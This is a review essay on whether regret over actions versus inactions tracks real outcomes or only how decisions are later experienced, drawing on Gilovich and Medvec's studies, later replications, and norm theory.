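# Regret over action and inaction: does it track real outcomes or only how decisions are later experienced?

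## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Regret is the unpleasant feeling that comes from believing one would be better off now had one chosen differently. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the early 1980s, and much of their work compares regret over things people did with regret over things they did not do. For example, two colleagues, Helen and Peter, receive the same job offer from another firm. Helen accepts and Peter stays. Five years later both are unhappy at work, and each wishes they had made the other choice.

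Most people would expect Helen to suffer more in the first weeks. As people look back over a longer period of their lives, the balance shifts towards regrets like Peter's. Psychologists call this shift the temporal pattern, though it can be modest. In *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, Richardson and Gilovich (2023) found that the lifetime regrets of 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum were split almost evenly between the two kinds.

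The shift could reflect how choices turned out, or only how long regret lasts. Older people have seen the results of their choices, so if they mostly wish they had taken more chances, perhaps those chances were worth taking and Peter should have gone. But the same pattern could appear if Peter's choice was no worse than Helen's and regret over staying lasts longer than regret over leaving.

Helen's and Peter's unhappiness doesn't show whether either of them made the worse choice. Suppose they are alike in everything that bears on the choice, so that her five years show what would have happened to him had he gone, and his show what would have happened to her had she stayed. They are equally unhappy, so neither lost anything by choosing as they did. Their regrets are sincere, but both are wrong to think they would have been happier had they chosen otherwise. In real life Peter has no such match,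 so he has to imagine the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had he chosen otherwise, and a researcher who wants to know whether he is right has to estimate it.

### Regret, disappointment and remorse

In a widely accepted definition, *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) describes regret as a "comparison-based emotion of self-blame" that people feel when they "realize or imagine" that a different decision would have left them better off. By this definition, people can regret a choice that was in fact the better one, because they need only imagine that the alternative would have been better.

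Decision theorists also use "regret" to mean the difference between what the best rejected option would have delivered and what the chosen option did deliver. If Peter's job is worth 40 on some scale of well-being and the new one would have been worth 55, his regret in this sense is 15, even if he never thinks about it. This difference does not depend on whether he acted. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) make the general point that in self-interested decisions the distinction between doing and not doing is, in itself, irrelevant. We can therefore ask how closely the feeling of regret matches this difference, and whether it matches equally well for people who acted and people who did not.

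*Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in the standard theory, a disappointed person compares the result with what they had expected from the option they chose, while a regretful person compares it with the option they turned down. If Peter had never received an offer and his firm had done badly, he would be disappointed. Zeelenberg and Pieters borrow an example from the psychologist Janet Landman in which the Tooth Fairy forgets a lost tooth, and the child is disappointed while the parents regret the lapse. Remorse concerns having done wrong, so Helen might feel it about leaving her old team in the middle of a project even if the move had made her happy.

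Survey respondents do not always separate regret from remorse and disappointment. Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, asked 77 people for the biggest regrets of their lives without defining regret, and they accept that the other two feelings sometimes influenced the answers. The effect was probably small, since only 10 of the 213 regrets concerned something outside the person's control, such as having had polio as a child. But Roese, Summerville and Fessel (2007), in *Regret and Behavior*, point out that any definition a researcher gives will closely resemble a question about counterfactual thoughts, so the answers may measure a thought more than a feeling.

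Matarazzo and colleagues reject the view that regret requires a free choice. In two scenario studies with 336 participants each, they described a woman who either kept or changed her job, sometimes freely and sometimes because she had no alternative. Participants thought she would feel strong regret over a forced choice even when it turned out well. These are judgements about an invented character, and ordinary speakers may well use "regret" more loosely than theorists do. Still, people may also report regret over inaction when they had no choice. Someone who says "I never went to university" may have been unable to afford it, in which case there was no declined chance to evaluate.

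People can also regret a decision that had no bad result. Zeelenberg and Pieters separate regret over an outcome from regret over the way one decided, and give the example of someone who drives home slightly drunk, arrives safely and regrets it the next morning. That person may be right to regret it, even though a record of outcomes would include no loss.

### What counts as an action

An action regret is regret over something one did. An inaction regret is regret over something one did not do. Roese and colleagues give an example of each from the stock market: buying Enron just before it collapsed, and failing to buy Google before its price rose sharply.

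Many cases are less clear, because "action" can mean either doing something rather than nothing, or changing one's situation rather than keeping the status quo. *At Least I Tried* (Itzkin, Van Dijk and Azar, 2016) combines both meanings when it describes inaction as "doing nothing or keeping the status quo". This usually does no harm. For example, Helen did something and thereby changed her situation, while Peter did neither.

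Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated the meanings. In one of their stories, workers at a removals firm end up permanently laid off. In some versions, the company transfers a worker to another firm unless he objects, so he changes employer if he does nothing and must act to keep his old job. Twenty people read four versions and ranked the workers by how bad each would feel. The table gives the average ranks for the job story, with lower numbers for workers expected to feel worse.

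| | Did nothing | Did something |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the old employer | 3.35 | 1.40 |
| Changed employer | 2.30 | 2.05 |

Participants ranked the worker who objected to the transfer, kept his old job and then lost it as the worst off, although his situation had not changed until the layoff. He is most fairly compared with the worker who let the transfer happen, because the company gave both the chance to object, and being asked may make the other option feel closer. Across five such stories, 14 of the 20 participants mostly ranked the objector as worse off, and 4 mostly ranked him as better off. The sample is small and the people judged were imaginary, but the result suggests that doing something affects these judgements more than changing something does. Evidence about one of these meanings of action therefore does not automatically apply to the other. For example, a finding that people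 who change jobs turn out happier is weak evidence about a worker who must speak up to keep the job he has.

Defaults further complicate the distinction between action and inaction. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, mention organ donation. Where enrolment is the default, a person who does nothing becomes a donor and so departs from the status quo. Feldman et al. conclude that the research literature defines "action" and "inaction" poorly.

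Whether a regret counts as one of action or inaction can also depend on its wording. "I left school" and "I did not stay in school" describe the same event, but the first reports an action and the second an inaction. Gilovich and Medvec met this difficulty with people who regretted joining the Navy at 18, since the regret could be about enlisting or about everything that enlisting ruled out. They classified each regret by what the speaker had stressed, and two judges agreed on 204 of the 213. Follow-up questions to some of the speakers indicated that the stressed part was what they regretted. The high agreement shows that judges can tell what a speaker stressed, but not that the event itself was an action rather than an inaction. A speaker's choice of words may also depend on how long ago the event took place.

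Observers also tend to assume that someone who feels regret has acted. In *Regret-action effect*, Feldman and Chen report an experiment in which 200 students read about a man who had considered changing an exam answer, without learning what he decided. When told that he felt regret, 80% guessed that he had changed the answer, compared with 51% when told that he felt none. This tendency would lead observers to classify doubtful cases as actions, so it could hardly explain a surplus of inaction regrets. Feldman and Chen also note that an inaction may be a decision not to act, a failure to decide or plain neglect. That makes inactions hard to count.

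### From a choice to a reported regret

Before a regret turns up in a survey, several things have to happen, and acting and not acting could differ at any of them:

1. The person had an occasion to act, and either took it or did not.
2. The choice was in fact worse than the foregone option, by a little or a lot.
3. The person came to believe that it was worse.
4. The feeling was strong enough, and lasted long enough, to come to mind when someone asked.

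The belief can fail to match the facts. Peter may never learn that the other firm would have suited him, or he may wrongly become convinced that it would have. Zeelenberg and Pieters cite experiments in which choosing one option made the rejected one more attractive, before any result could have justified the change.

In the outcome account, the difference arises at the second step. Inaction regrets prevail because declined options would have turned out better more often than accepted ones turned out badly, or because the losses from declining were larger. This could happen if people are too cautious and accept only offers that look clearly superior. In the experience account, the difference arises in the last two steps, because people feel, justify and remember equally good or bad results differently depending on whether they acted. The accounts are compatible, since excess caution could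 lead people to make more mistaken refusals, which they could then remember better than mistaken actions.

People can have more regrets about inaction simply because they decline more chances than they take, even if neither account is correct. Suppose someone declines 100 chances and takes 20, and a quarter of each are mistakes. That gives 25 mistaken inactions and 5 mistaken actions. If the person recognises every mistake and regrets each one equally strongly for equally long, 25 of the 30 regrets, or 83%, concern inaction.

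The 25 missed opportunities in this example are real losses, but they are no reason to accept offers more often in general. The other 75 refusals were right, so a person who had accepted all 100 offers would have been wrong three times out of four. The number of regrets is also a poor guide to error rates. If all 20 actions had been mistakes, inaction regrets would still outnumber action regrets 25 to 20, even though acting would have gone wrong at four times the rate of declining.

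Asking only for a person's single biggest regret does not solve this problem. If the strength of regrets varies by chance in the same way for action and inaction, the strongest of the 30 has a 25 in 30 chance of concerning inaction, again 83%. Gilovich and Medvec worried that people might feel each action regret more sharply but have fewer of them, so they asked a further group to compare their greatest action regret with their greatest inaction regret. This stops many small regrets from adding up to a large total, but it still favors the more numerous kind, since the worst of 25 will usually be worse than the worst of 5.

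The more common kind of regret can also be the less intense one. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (Towers, Williams and colleagues, 2016), a postal survey of 500 people about their greatest life regret, found that inaction regrets were more common but action regrets were slightly more intense.

The figure of 83% can come about in other ways as well. In the table below, each pair gives actions before inactions.

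| Source of the difference | Occasions | Actual mistakes | Regrets still felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers alone | 20 and 100 | 5 and 25 | 5 and 25 |
| Outcome account | 50 and 50 | 5 and 25 | 5 and 25 |
| Experience account | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 5 and 25 |

A survey of regrets records only the last column. A mixture of causes can produce the same result. If people act and decline equally often, but declining goes wrong twice as often and the resulting regret is two and a half times as likely to last, inaction regrets again outnumber action regrets by five to one. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence on the earlier columns, especially on what would have happened had people chosen the options they passed up.

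Regret matters even if the experience account is right, because how a person feels about the past is part of how well their life is going. Zeelenberg and Pieters cite studies that link regret to lower well-being and to rumination, although unhappy people may also be quicker to find things to regret. How much long-term inaction regrets hurt is disputed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman held that they are mostly wistful and not very troubling, while Gilovich and Medvec held that the pain lingers. The three set out to resolve the disagreement together in *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998). If Peter's regret does hurt for thirty years, staying harmed him in that way, even if the other job would have been no better. He could not have avoided that harm by comparing the two jobs more carefully, though, because he would have needed evidence about how such feelings develop.

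## What people regret: the surveys, experiments and replications

In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to compare two imaginary shareholders. Mr Paul owned shares in company A and considered switching to company B, but decided against it. Mr George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Both men then learned that they would have been $1,200 better off with shares in company B.

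Each man's regret, in the decision theorist's sense, is $1,200. But Gilovich and Medvec report that when Kahneman and Tversky asked who would feel greater regret, 92% of respondents chose George. This is the action effect: people judge the same bad result more regrettable when it came from acting than from not acting. In *The Psychology of Preferences*, Kahneman and Tversky concluded more generally that regret over a loss tends to be more intense when an action caused the loss.

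Both men fall short by the same amount, so the size of the loss can't explain the difference in judged regret. But the respondents were judging how strangers in a story would feel when they first heard the bad news. The 92% is also the share of respondents who thought George would feel worse, not a measure of how much worse. It would have been 100% if everyone had expected him to feel very slightly worse.

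The effect may also depend on George having abandoned an earlier choice. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, gave Iranian participants the shareholder story and similar stories about jobs, university courses and parties during the Covid pandemic. Participants could also answer that both characters would feel the same. In some versions the person who acted gave up something they had already chosen, as George did. The 37 people who read these versions with bad endings expected that person to feel more regret. In other versions nobody had chosen anything yet, so acting meant buying shares or taking a job for the first time. The answers of the 43 people who read those showed no reliable difference between the characters. Ritov and Baron's result with the removals workers is evidence against this explanation, since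 participants ranked the man who spoke up to keep his old job as the worst off. All of these groups were small.

Some stories reverse the effect. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a replication of earlier work on harmful acts and omissions, participants expected slightly more regret from characters who let harm happen than from characters who caused it. They also judged causing harm to be more intentional, and the more intent they saw, the less regret they expected.

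### Gilovich and Medvec's five studies

When people talk about their own lives, they often regret things they failed to do, such as working harder at college or spending more time with their children. Gilovich and Medvec wanted to know whether this really conflicts with the shareholder result. They first telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and asked which they regretted more, the things they had done or those they had not. Forty-five (75%) chose the things they had not done.

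They then asked 30 adults around Chicago to compare their greatest regret of action with their greatest regret of inaction, and 21 (70%) chose the inaction as the greater regret. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%.

Next came the collection of 213 regrets. The 77 people who supplied them were 40 students, 16 clerical and custodial staff and 10 retired professors at Cornell University, plus 11 nursing-home residents. Leaving out the 10 regrets about events beyond the person's control, 128 concerned inactions and 75 concerned actions, or 63% against 37%. Gilovich and Medvec also sorted the regrets into matching pairs:

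| Inaction regret | Number | Matching action regret | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed educational opportunities | 21 | Bad educational choice | 3 |
| Failed to seize the moment | 21 | Rushed in too soon | 17 |
| Too little time with friends and relatives | 15 | Spent time badly | 4 |
| Missed romance | 13 | Unwise romance | 10 |
| Did not pursue an interest | 11 | Wasted time on an interest | 0 |
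| Missed career opportunity or too little effort | 7 | Bad career decision or wasted effort | 3 |
| Did not make a financial transaction | 2 | Unwise financial action | 6 |
| Other | 38 | Other | 32 |

Inaction regrets outnumber action regrets by 53. Education, time with friends and relatives, and neglected interests account for 40 of that difference. The two kinds are about equally common in romance and in the choice between seizing the moment and waiting. Action regrets are more common with money, though the numbers are tiny.

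Many of the surplus regrets don't seem to involve a declined option, which matters for the outcome account. Gilovich and Medvec note that people often regret an accumulated failure, such as never getting closer to their parents, rather than a decision they made at a particular moment. A regret like Peter's, about a single job offer, may not be typical of the regrets that produce the majority.

The interviews gave only weak evidence that the balance between regretted actions and inactions changes with age. Inactions made up 74% of regrets among the professors and nursing-home residents and 61% among the students and staff, a difference that could be due to chance. When Gilovich and Medvec asked teenagers the question from their telephone survey, the answers split evenly between actions and inactions.

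To study how time affects regret more directly, they gave 80 students a story much like Helen and Peter's. Dave and Jim are only moderately satisfied with their universities, and both agonise over transferring. Dave stays and Jim transfers. Both decisions turn out badly, and each man wishes he had done what the other did. 76% of the students thought Jim would feel more regret on first learning of the mistake, but 64% thought Dave would feel more regret in the long run.

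Asking people both questions in a row might lead them to think the answers should differ. Gilovich and Medvec therefore repeated the experiment, putting each question to a separate group, and got nearly the same results. Jim was chosen by 76% of the 34 students asked about the short term, and Dave by 62% of the 42 asked about the long run.

Both decisions in the story are mistakes, so the students' forecast fits the experience account. But nothing in the story makes the two mistakes equally large, and the students may have imagined that Dave lost more over the years. They were also young and guessing about other people's distant futures.

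In the last of the five studies, Gilovich and Medvec approached 32 adults at bus stops, laundry rooms and similar places in Ithaca, New York. They asked them to recall their own most regrettable action and inaction, both from the past week and from their whole lives, and to say which they regretted more in each period. For the past week, 53% chose the action, while 84% chose the inaction for their whole lives.

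This is the result people cite most often for the temporal pattern, but it comes from only 32 people. Eighteen gave the same answer for both periods. Of the other 14, 13 moved from action to inaction and one moved the other way. A split that uneven is unlikely to be chance, but so small a sample gives only a rough idea of how large the shift is in general. Regrets from the past week were split almost evenly, so the study found no action effect in people's own recent regrets. The evidence that actions hurt more at first came from the stories.

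Comparing regrets from the past week with regrets from a lifetime also means comparing different events. What someone most regrets not doing last week might be calling a friend, while what they most regret not doing in their life might be going to university. The study could not show how either regret had changed since it began. Gilovich and Medvec suggested several reasons why regret over actions might fade and regret over inactions might persist, but people could have given the same answers simply because weeks and lifetimes contain different kinds of mistakes.

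### The replications

In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman published a replication of four of the designs, leaving out the interviews. It grew out of Yeung's thesis, *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021), which recruited 988 participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and followed a plan registered in advance. For questions with two possible answers, Yeung's effect sizes equal the difference between the shares of participants who chose each one. The table shows these differences in percentage points, so 50 means that 75% chose one answer and 25% chose the other.

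| Question | Leading answer in 1994 | Lead in 1994 | Lead in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind do you regret more in your life? | Inaction | 50 | 25 |
| Transfer story, same people asked both questions: at first | Action | 53 | 23 |
| Transfer story, same people asked both questions: in the long run | Inaction | 28 | 15 |
| Transfer story, separate groups: at first | Action | 53 | 24 |
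| Transfer story, separate groups: in the long run | Inaction | 24 | 10 |
| Your own greatest regret of each kind: past week | Action, narrowly | 6 | 5, within chance |
| Your own greatest regret of each kind: whole life | Inaction | 69 | 4, within chance |

The telephone question and both versions of the transfer story gave the same pattern as before, with leads about half as large. The recall study did not, as its lifetime majority of 84% shrank to a nearly even split. Yeung's margin of error rules out a lead above about 13 points.

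Yeung suggests that the meaning of "action" may explain the failure. In the transfer story, action means changing and inaction means staying, whereas in the recall study they mean doing and not doing. That could be part of the explanation, but the telephone question is also about things people did and did not do, and a clear majority chose inaction when answering it in the same replication. A more important difference may be that participants in the recall study must supply one regret of each kind before choosing, so many small inaction regrets can't add up as they can in answers to the telephone question.

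Yeung also found that participants attributed more responsibility for actions than for inactions, in both the short and the long term. Responsibility alone therefore doesn't explain why they expected regret to shift towards inaction over time.

Gilovich and Jerry Richardson returned to the recall study with an exhibit in the Chicago museum mentioned earlier. Visitors took a card that asked about either the last few days or their life so far. They wrote down one thing they had done and one thing they had not done, then hung the card on one of two pegs to show which they regretted more. Among visitors asked about the last few days, 58% regretted the action more, compared with 51% of those asked about their life so far, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

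The balance of regrets moved towards inaction by about 7 percentage points as the period lengthened, compared with about 37 in Ithaca. Richardson and Gilovich call their result a partial replication, which seems fair, because the shift appeared again among 2,600 people but there was no longer a majority for inaction when people considered their whole lives.

They offer two explanations for the difference. A museum is a noisy place to run a study, and visitors read the instructions themselves, often in company. Museums also attract families, so many visitors may have been too young for inaction regrets to build up. But the visitors' youth could explain why most didn't regret inaction more only if hardly any adults took part. The teenagers in 1994 split evenly, so a museum full of teenagers would have given about 50%, and adults like those in Ithaca would have pushed the figure well above that.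 Yeung's participants were adults, and they split evenly too. The 84% from Ithaca was more likely a large overestimate, as results from very small samples often are.

### How common inaction regrets are

People often summarise this research by saying that we most regret what we did not do. That could mean that inaction regrets are more common, that they are more intense, or that they become more prominent relative to action regrets over time, and the evidence differs for each claim.

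Inaction regrets seem to be somewhat more common when people can name any regret. In the largest survey, *Results of the American Regret Project*, the writer Daniel Pink (2022) asked 4,489 Americans to describe one significant regret and classify it themselves. He weighted the answers to match the adult population and found that 57% of people had described an inaction and 36% an action, while 7% were not sure. Towers and colleagues surveyed people from the New Zealand electoral roll by post, and independent coders classified 54% of the participants' greatest life regrets as inactions.

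Bonnefon and Zhang (2007), in *The Intensity of Recent and Distant Life Regrets*, asked 957 adults in France to think of something they regretted. Of the 766 whose regret was more than a year old, 56% regretted something they had not done. Together with the 63% from the Cornell interviews, this puts the usual share of regrets about inaction somewhere between 54% and a little over 60%, a consistent but modest majority.

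The majority for inaction disappears in the two large studies that had each person compare their greatest regret over an action with their greatest regret over an inaction. This is some evidence that the majority depends on people having more inactions to choose from. Yeung found both results in a single replication, with a 25-point lead for inaction on the telephone question and no reliable lead when people compared their greatest regrets.

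Evidence from other cultures is thinner. Bonnefon and Zhang list a cross-cultural study by Gilovich, Wang, Regan and Nishina (2003) among the surveys in which long-term regrets mostly concerned inactions, and they found the same pattern in their own French data. The Iranian experiment found an action effect when acting meant abandoning an earlier choice, but it used imaginary people and did not measure long-term regret. The tendency for long-term regrets to concern inaction is therefore not limited to Americans, although most of the data come from Western countries.

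### How intense they are

Most of the studies so far counted regrets or asked which of two was worse. Towers and colleagues asked people to rate their greatest regret from 1 to 9. Action regrets averaged 6.27 and inaction regrets 5.71. This gap is small compared with the variation between people. Regrets were also more intense when the decision had broken one of the person's own rules for living, and when it concerned family, friends or partners. Both of these features mattered more than whether the person had acted.

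Bonnefon and Zhang found that regrets over actions and inactions did not reliably differ in intensity, whether recent or distant, after accounting for how serious the consequences were and how good people's reasons had been. Towers and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by J. Feldman, Miyamoto and Loftus in which inaction regrets were more common but no more intense.

Results for students' academic regrets are similar. Ranellucci (2025), in *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets*, asked students at an American university for their most severe academic regret and whether it concerned something they had done or not done. Among 118 students on a computer science course, regrets about inaction were slightly less intense than regrets about action (2.39 against 2.82 on a five-point scale). Among 138 students from across the university, most of them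 in education, the two kinds of regret did not reliably differ in intensity, but regrets about inaction came with slightly fewer intrusive thoughts. The average ages in the two groups were about 20 and 27, so these results provide little evidence about regrets that are decades old.

In these surveys, inaction regrets were either as intense as action regrets or less intense. But this result depends partly on which feelings count as intensity. Ranellucci dropped "sentimental" and "nostalgic" from the scale because answers to them did not correlate well with the rest. Those feelings are close to the wistfulness that Kahneman thought typical of old inaction regrets.

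In *Varieties of regret*, Kahneman, Gilovich and Medvec found that action regrets bring mainly "hot" emotions such as anger. According to Bonnefon and Zhang, the paper also identified a second kind of inaction regret, close to despair, which is less heated than anger but more painful than wistfulness. A rating of overall intensity probably captures anger and despair better than wistfulness. So a person may think often, and with real sadness, about something they never did and still rate the regret as low.

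Regret was also more intense when people thought the consequences had been more serious. In the French survey, this correlation was 0.59 for recent actions and 0.29 for recent inactions, but almost the same for distant ones (0.41 and 0.37). Bonnefon and Zhang infer that people see the consequences of an action at once but those of an inaction only later. If they are right, people would base their regrets about inaction on better information as time passes.

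But the severity ratings came from the people who had the regrets, and they could have been wrong about what they had missed. Peter may rate the consequences of staying as severe because he regrets staying. The same problem affects a telephone survey of Americans that Mike Morrison and Neal Roese published in 2011. They reported that more severe losses were associated with more inaction regrets. This appears to favor the outcome account, but it would be much stronger evidence if someone other than the regretful person had measured the losses.

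### Whether the balance shifts with time

The share of inaction regrets seems to rise as people look further back, but by much less than the 1994 recall study suggested. In the museum study, it rose from 42% for the last few days to 49% for a lifetime. In France, it was 48% for regrets less than a year old and 56% for older ones, but this difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase. Yeung's recall study found no shift.

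Morrison and Roese interviewed 370 people aged 19 to 103, according to *Time*, and asked when the regretted event had happened and whether they regretted acting or failing to act. Kellogg Insight's *The Biggest Regret of All* (2012) reports that older regrets were more often about inaction, regardless of race, education, marital status or age.

A 70-year-old's regrets may differ from a 20-year-old's because the events happened longer ago or because the person is older. Nolte, Lewis and Löckenhoff, whose research Winerman summarised for the American Psychological Association, complain that earlier work on age and regret failed to separate these two explanations. If the pattern holds at different ages, as Morrison and Roese found, then how long ago the event happened probably matters in its own right.

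People expect regret to shift from action to inaction over time more than they report in their own lives. In Yeung's replication of the transfer story, action led by 23 points at first and inaction led by 15 points in the long run, so about 19% of participants switched sides. The corresponding figure in the museum study was about 7%. The temporal pattern may appeal to people partly because it agrees with what they already believe about regret.

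The share of inaction regrets could also grow because action regrets fade while inaction regrets stay equally intense. Towers and colleagues studied regrets that were on average 22 years old and found almost no relation between a regret's age and its intensity. Action regrets were more intense than inaction regrets, and if anything the gap was wider among older regrets. They conclude that the growth of inaction regrets is an illusion that arises because researchers counted regrets instead of measuring their intensity.

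Their data can't establish that, because they asked people for the greatest regret of their lives. Suppose Helen is miserable about changing jobs for two years and then stops minding. Twenty years later, she will name some other regret. The old action regrets in the survey are the ones that stayed strong, so they would look intense even if most action regrets had faded. Such fading would also raise the share of inaction regrets among the ones people still name.

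The shift in relative weight is therefore probably real but small, and there is no good evidence that inaction regrets become more intense with age. To find out which kind of regret changes, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same regrets repeatedly over many years, which none of the studies described here did.

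## Why a failed action hurts more at first: norms, agency and attention

People expect the shareholder who switched to feel more regret. The most influential explanation is that people find it easier to imagine not having done something they did than to imagine having done something they didn't.

### Norm theory

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, argue that people often work out what would have been normal only after something has happened. An event brings alternatives to mind, some remembered from similar occasions and others invented on the spot. The event seems abnormal if a different course of events comes to mind easily, but if no strong alternative does, it seems normal even when nobody had predicted it.

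When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they change the features that are easiest to imagine otherwise. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about Mr Jones, who dies on his way home when a truck runs a red light. In one version he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route, and in the other he had left early and taken his usual route. Participants then completed the sentence "If only ..." as his family might have. A different time or route would have saved him in either version, but over 80% of the answers that mentioned time or route changed the unusual one back to what was usual.

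Kahneman and Miller also propose that a misfortune hurts more when its causes seem abnormal, an effect they call emotional amplification. They illustrate it with two men who share a car to the airport and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, but the other was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. Of 138 people, 96% thought the man whose flight was delayed would be more upset. Both men expected to miss their flights and did, so neither the result nor their expectations can explain the answer. But the man with the delayed flight only has to imagine saving five minutes to catch it, while the other has to imagine saving 30.

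To explain the action effect, we must also assume that not acting is usually the normal course. Kahneman and Miller suggest that people find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than to imagine doing something they didn't. Helen can undo her move by imagining that she turned the offer down and carried on as before, while Peter has to imagine a new office, new colleagues and whatever would have followed.

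The theory also predicts differences in regret between two people who both acted. Suppose one driver almost never picks up hitch-hikers and another often does. Each picks up a man who robs him. In Kahneman and Miller's sample, 88% expected the first driver to feel more regret, although 77% thought other people would criticise the second more. Regret therefore does not simply match the blame people expect from others. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports a successful preregistered replication of experiments of this kind with 684 participants.

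### When acting is the normal course

If people regret actions more because actions are unusual, the difference should shrink or reverse when acting is the normal thing to do. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) tested this with a story about two football coaches. One coach fields three new players, the other leaves his team unchanged, and both teams lose. Some of the Dutch students who read the story learned that both teams had also lost their previous match, some that both had won it, and the rest learned nothing about it.

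The table below combines answers from three experiments about which coach would feel more regret (130 students per row). It also gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from one of those experiments (25 students per row). The coach who changed his team comes first in each pair.

| Previous match | Expected more regret from the coach who changed his team | Regret | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
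| Won | 91% | 5.2 and 3.3 | 4.6 and 2.9 |
| No information | 78% | 4.9 and 4.0 | 4.0 and 4.0 |
| Lost | 31% | 2.9 and 4.8 | 3.2 and 5.2 |

After an earlier defeat, most students expected the passive coach to feel more regret, which is called the inaction effect. In a further experiment with 100 students, the team had lost to either another amateur team or a top professional one. When the opponents were amateurs, 38 of 50 students chose the passive coach, compared with 27 of 50 when they were professionals. So the defeat seems to matter because it is a sign that the team needs changing, and a loss to professionals is little evidence of that.

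The reversal applies to regret but not to disappointment. In the last experiment, 32 of the 50 students who read about an earlier defeat expected the coach who did nothing to feel more regret, but 37 expected the coach who changed the team to feel more disappointment, apparently because they thought the change had raised his hopes. Researchers who mix the two emotions in a survey could easily miss the inaction effect.

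Itzkin and colleagues gave the version with the earlier defeat to 330 Israeli adults. Only 55% chose the passive coach, a majority small enough to be due to chance. But in the shareholder story, 75% of the same people had chosen the man who switched. A previous bad result therefore probably weakens the action effect a good deal, but it is less certain that it fully reverses the effect.

Social customs can also make action the normal choice. In *Norm theory and the action-effect* (2017), Feldman and Albarracín rewrote the shareholder story so that the two men belonged to a firm or family that valued either action or caution. In their first experiment, with 76 Americans, 88% of those who read about a cautious firm expected the man who switched to feel more regret, compared with 72% when the firm had no stated preference and 56% when it valued action. In the second experiment, with 154 people,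 the preference came from colleagues instead of management, and the corresponding figures were 87%, 71% and 48%.

Feldman and Albarracín describe the last figure as a reversal, but 48% is close to an even split. In their third experiment, 116 people imagined making the investment themselves in a society that valued either action or inaction. In the inactive society, they expected to regret switching far more than staying. In the active one, they expected to regret staying slightly more, but this difference could again be due to chance. So social norms can remove the action effect, but it isn't clear that they can reverse it. An earlier defeat may be more effective because it gives the coach a reason to change something, whereas a firm's preference for action is no evidence that a particular share will rise.

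What counts as normal may also depend on where a person starts. Sepehrinia and colleagues found that their Iranian participants showed a reliable action effect for regret only when acting meant abandoning an earlier choice. Their explanation is that people who have already chosen have put time and effort into their choice and may look inconsistent if they abandon it, so staying becomes the normal course. The difference between the two kinds of action was modest. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that both characters would feel the same and higher scores meant stronger feelings after acting, the average was 3.5 for changing an earlier choice and 3.2 for doing something new. This difference came from the stories about jobs and university courses. In the stories about shares and parties, the two kinds of action gave similar results.

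One version of the job story may reverse the effect. In it, neither character has a job, and one accepts an offer while the other turns one down. Both would have been better off choosing differently. The article's text lists the result among the action effects, but the negative test statistic and the group averages indicate that the 48 participants expected more regret from the person who turned the job down. That would fit norm theory, since taking a job is normal for someone out of work.

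Sepehrinia and colleagues also gave some participants stories with happy endings, and these participants expected the character who had acted to feel more joy than the one who had not, whether or not acting meant abandoning an earlier choice. Norm theory can explain this too, because an abnormal cause should amplify pleasant feelings as well as unpleasant ones. If these judgements match what people feel, a record of regrets alone leaves out the extra joy people feel when their actions turn out well.

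### Responsibility and reasons

Actions may also hurt more because of the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused the outcome oneself. Feldman and Chen cite research in which people saw actions as more intentional and more blameworthy than inactions. Since regret involves self-blame, a stronger sense of agency should make it stronger right away. But agency may offer some comfort later, because a person who acted can say "at least I tried".

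The ratings of the two coaches give some support to the first idea. Students held the active coach more responsible for the new defeat after a win, and the passive coach more responsible after a loss. They also expected the coach they held more responsible to feel more regret. When Zeelenberg and colleagues adjusted for responsibility, the earlier win or loss no longer predicted regret in one experiment, and its effect fell by almost half in another.

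But responsibility can't be the whole explanation. When students knew nothing about the previous match, they rated the coaches equally responsible, but 19 of 25 still expected more regret from the one who had changed his team. In Feldman and Albarracín's second experiment, 77% thought the man who switched was more responsible for his loss. The firm's customs did not reliably change that judgement, although they did change expected regret. Whether the men had decided deliberately or by tossing a coin made no reliable difference to expected regret.

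Having good reasons may matter as well. Connolly and Zeelenberg proposed decision justification theory in 2002. *Action orientation, consistency and feelings of regret* (McElroy and Dowd, 2007) summarises the theory as saying that regret comes both from comparing the outcome with some standard and from feeling that one chose badly. A good reason can reduce the feeling of having chosen badly without changing how the outcome compares. If Helen left because her old firm was about to close her department, she may still wish she had stayed, but she has less to blame herself for.

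This theory could explain why the action effect is strong in stories and hard to find in people's own recent regrets. Zeelenberg and colleagues point out that readers of the shareholder story never learn why either man made his decision. People who recall a regret from the past week usually do know their reasons, and there is no obvious reason to expect these to be worse when they acted. If the theory is right, we should expect the near-even split in the Ithaca study. Zeelenberg and colleagues accept that their data can't test the idea.

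Norms seem to affect regret through more than making a decision easier to justify. In Feldman and Albarracín's fourth experiment, with 329 people, the two men were cousins who made their decisions in private. Their family's habits changed how much regret participants expected each man to feel, but not how justified participants thought each decision was.

The best evidence that people take comfort from having tried comes from Itzkin and colleagues. In some of their stories, the characters had a reason to change something, such as being unhappy at university. Expected regret over a failed action averaged 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 in these stories and 69 in the others. Expected regret over a failed inaction averaged 58 and 56, respectively, which is not a reliable difference. So having a reason to act seems to reduce expected regret over failed action more than it increases expected regret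 over failed inaction. However, the stories also differed in other ways, and the Dutch students did expect more regret from the passive coach after an earlier defeat.

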